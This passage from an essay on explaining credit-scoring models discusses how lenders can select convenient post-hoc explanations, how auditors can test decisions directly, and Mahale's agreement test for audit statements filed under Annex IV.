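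Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings are either trivial or harmful, since they can make an arbitrary choice look objective. They also say that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. That is convincing for feature scores, which depend on how one defines a feature's "share" of the decision, but less so for counterfactuals, because "low debt would have got you the loan" is either true or false. A lender can still choose which true counterfactuals to disclose, and that freedom is dangerous.

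### Can rules limit the choice?

One remedy is for regulators to specify the method, its settings and the reference data in advance. A lender could then no longer choose the explanation it liked. But it would still choose the model, and the two points cards show that this choice alone can change the principal reason. A fixed method can also work badly for some applicants, as the credit use example shows.

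Another remedy is to give auditors access to the system, and Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of it. An auditor who can only submit cases and see the results can check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. One who also has the code and training data can check whether the lender implemented its explanation method properly and didn't tamper with it. Neither auditor can prove that one reasonable setting for the method is correct and another wrong. Refused applicants might get a limited version of the first level of access by pooling their decisions and explanations.

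Bordt and colleagues think an auditor with access to the lender's model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. She could choose her own set of applicants and compare approval rates for men and women, or change only an applicant's sex and run the model again. These tests are better for finding discrimination than explanations written by the company under investigation.

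Explanations are still useful, because refused applicants need them and a written reason commits the lender to a claim that others can test. If the lender cites debt as the decisive factor, an auditor can rerun the application with less debt and see whether the decision changes. This works best if the rules require the lender to report every change that would have reversed the refusal by itself, because the auditor can then check for omissions as well as errors.

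Bordt and colleagues add that if society won't give lenders any discretion, it has to forbid black boxes in these settings. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research on this. A readable model would at least let an applicant see the rule itself, whichever reason the lender emphasised.

### Would two auditors file the same account?

Even honest auditors may choose differently. Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if a second competent auditor would reach the same conclusion, and proposes a test for explanations filed with a regulator. Analyse the system in every defensible way, and find the share of analyses that produce the most common statement. The statement is fit to file if

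share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the amount of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of analyses have to agree.

None of the statements about GPT-2's circuits passed, as their high flip rates would suggest. The coarsest statement for an affected person came closest, with 72.9% of analyses agreeing on it. Standardising the method would be difficult because the success measure, which affected the statements most, accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size. A standards body that tried to make the circuits more alike in size would have fixed the wrong setting. One of the seven published search options also didn't run on the software's own standard task.

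Annex IV requires a description of a system's "general logic". That doesn't obviously require identifying a circuit inside the network, although Mahale calls the study of networks' internal mechanisms the obvious source of evidence for Annex IV. The lender could instead describe what its model predicts, which facts it uses and how its decisions respond when those facts change.

Auditors would agree much more easily on an account of this kind. Two auditors who change one fact at a time for the refused applicant will get the same results. With hundreds of inputs, they might still disagree about how large a change to test, or whether to change debt and the ratio of debt to income together. A regulator could settle those questions in advance, and the auditors could record any that remained.

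However, agreement among auditors doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every lender had to write "insufficient ability to repay" on every refusal, all auditors would file the same statement, and it would pass Mahale's test. But it would be false for any applicant the model refused for another reason, so auditors would still have to test the statement against the model's decisions.
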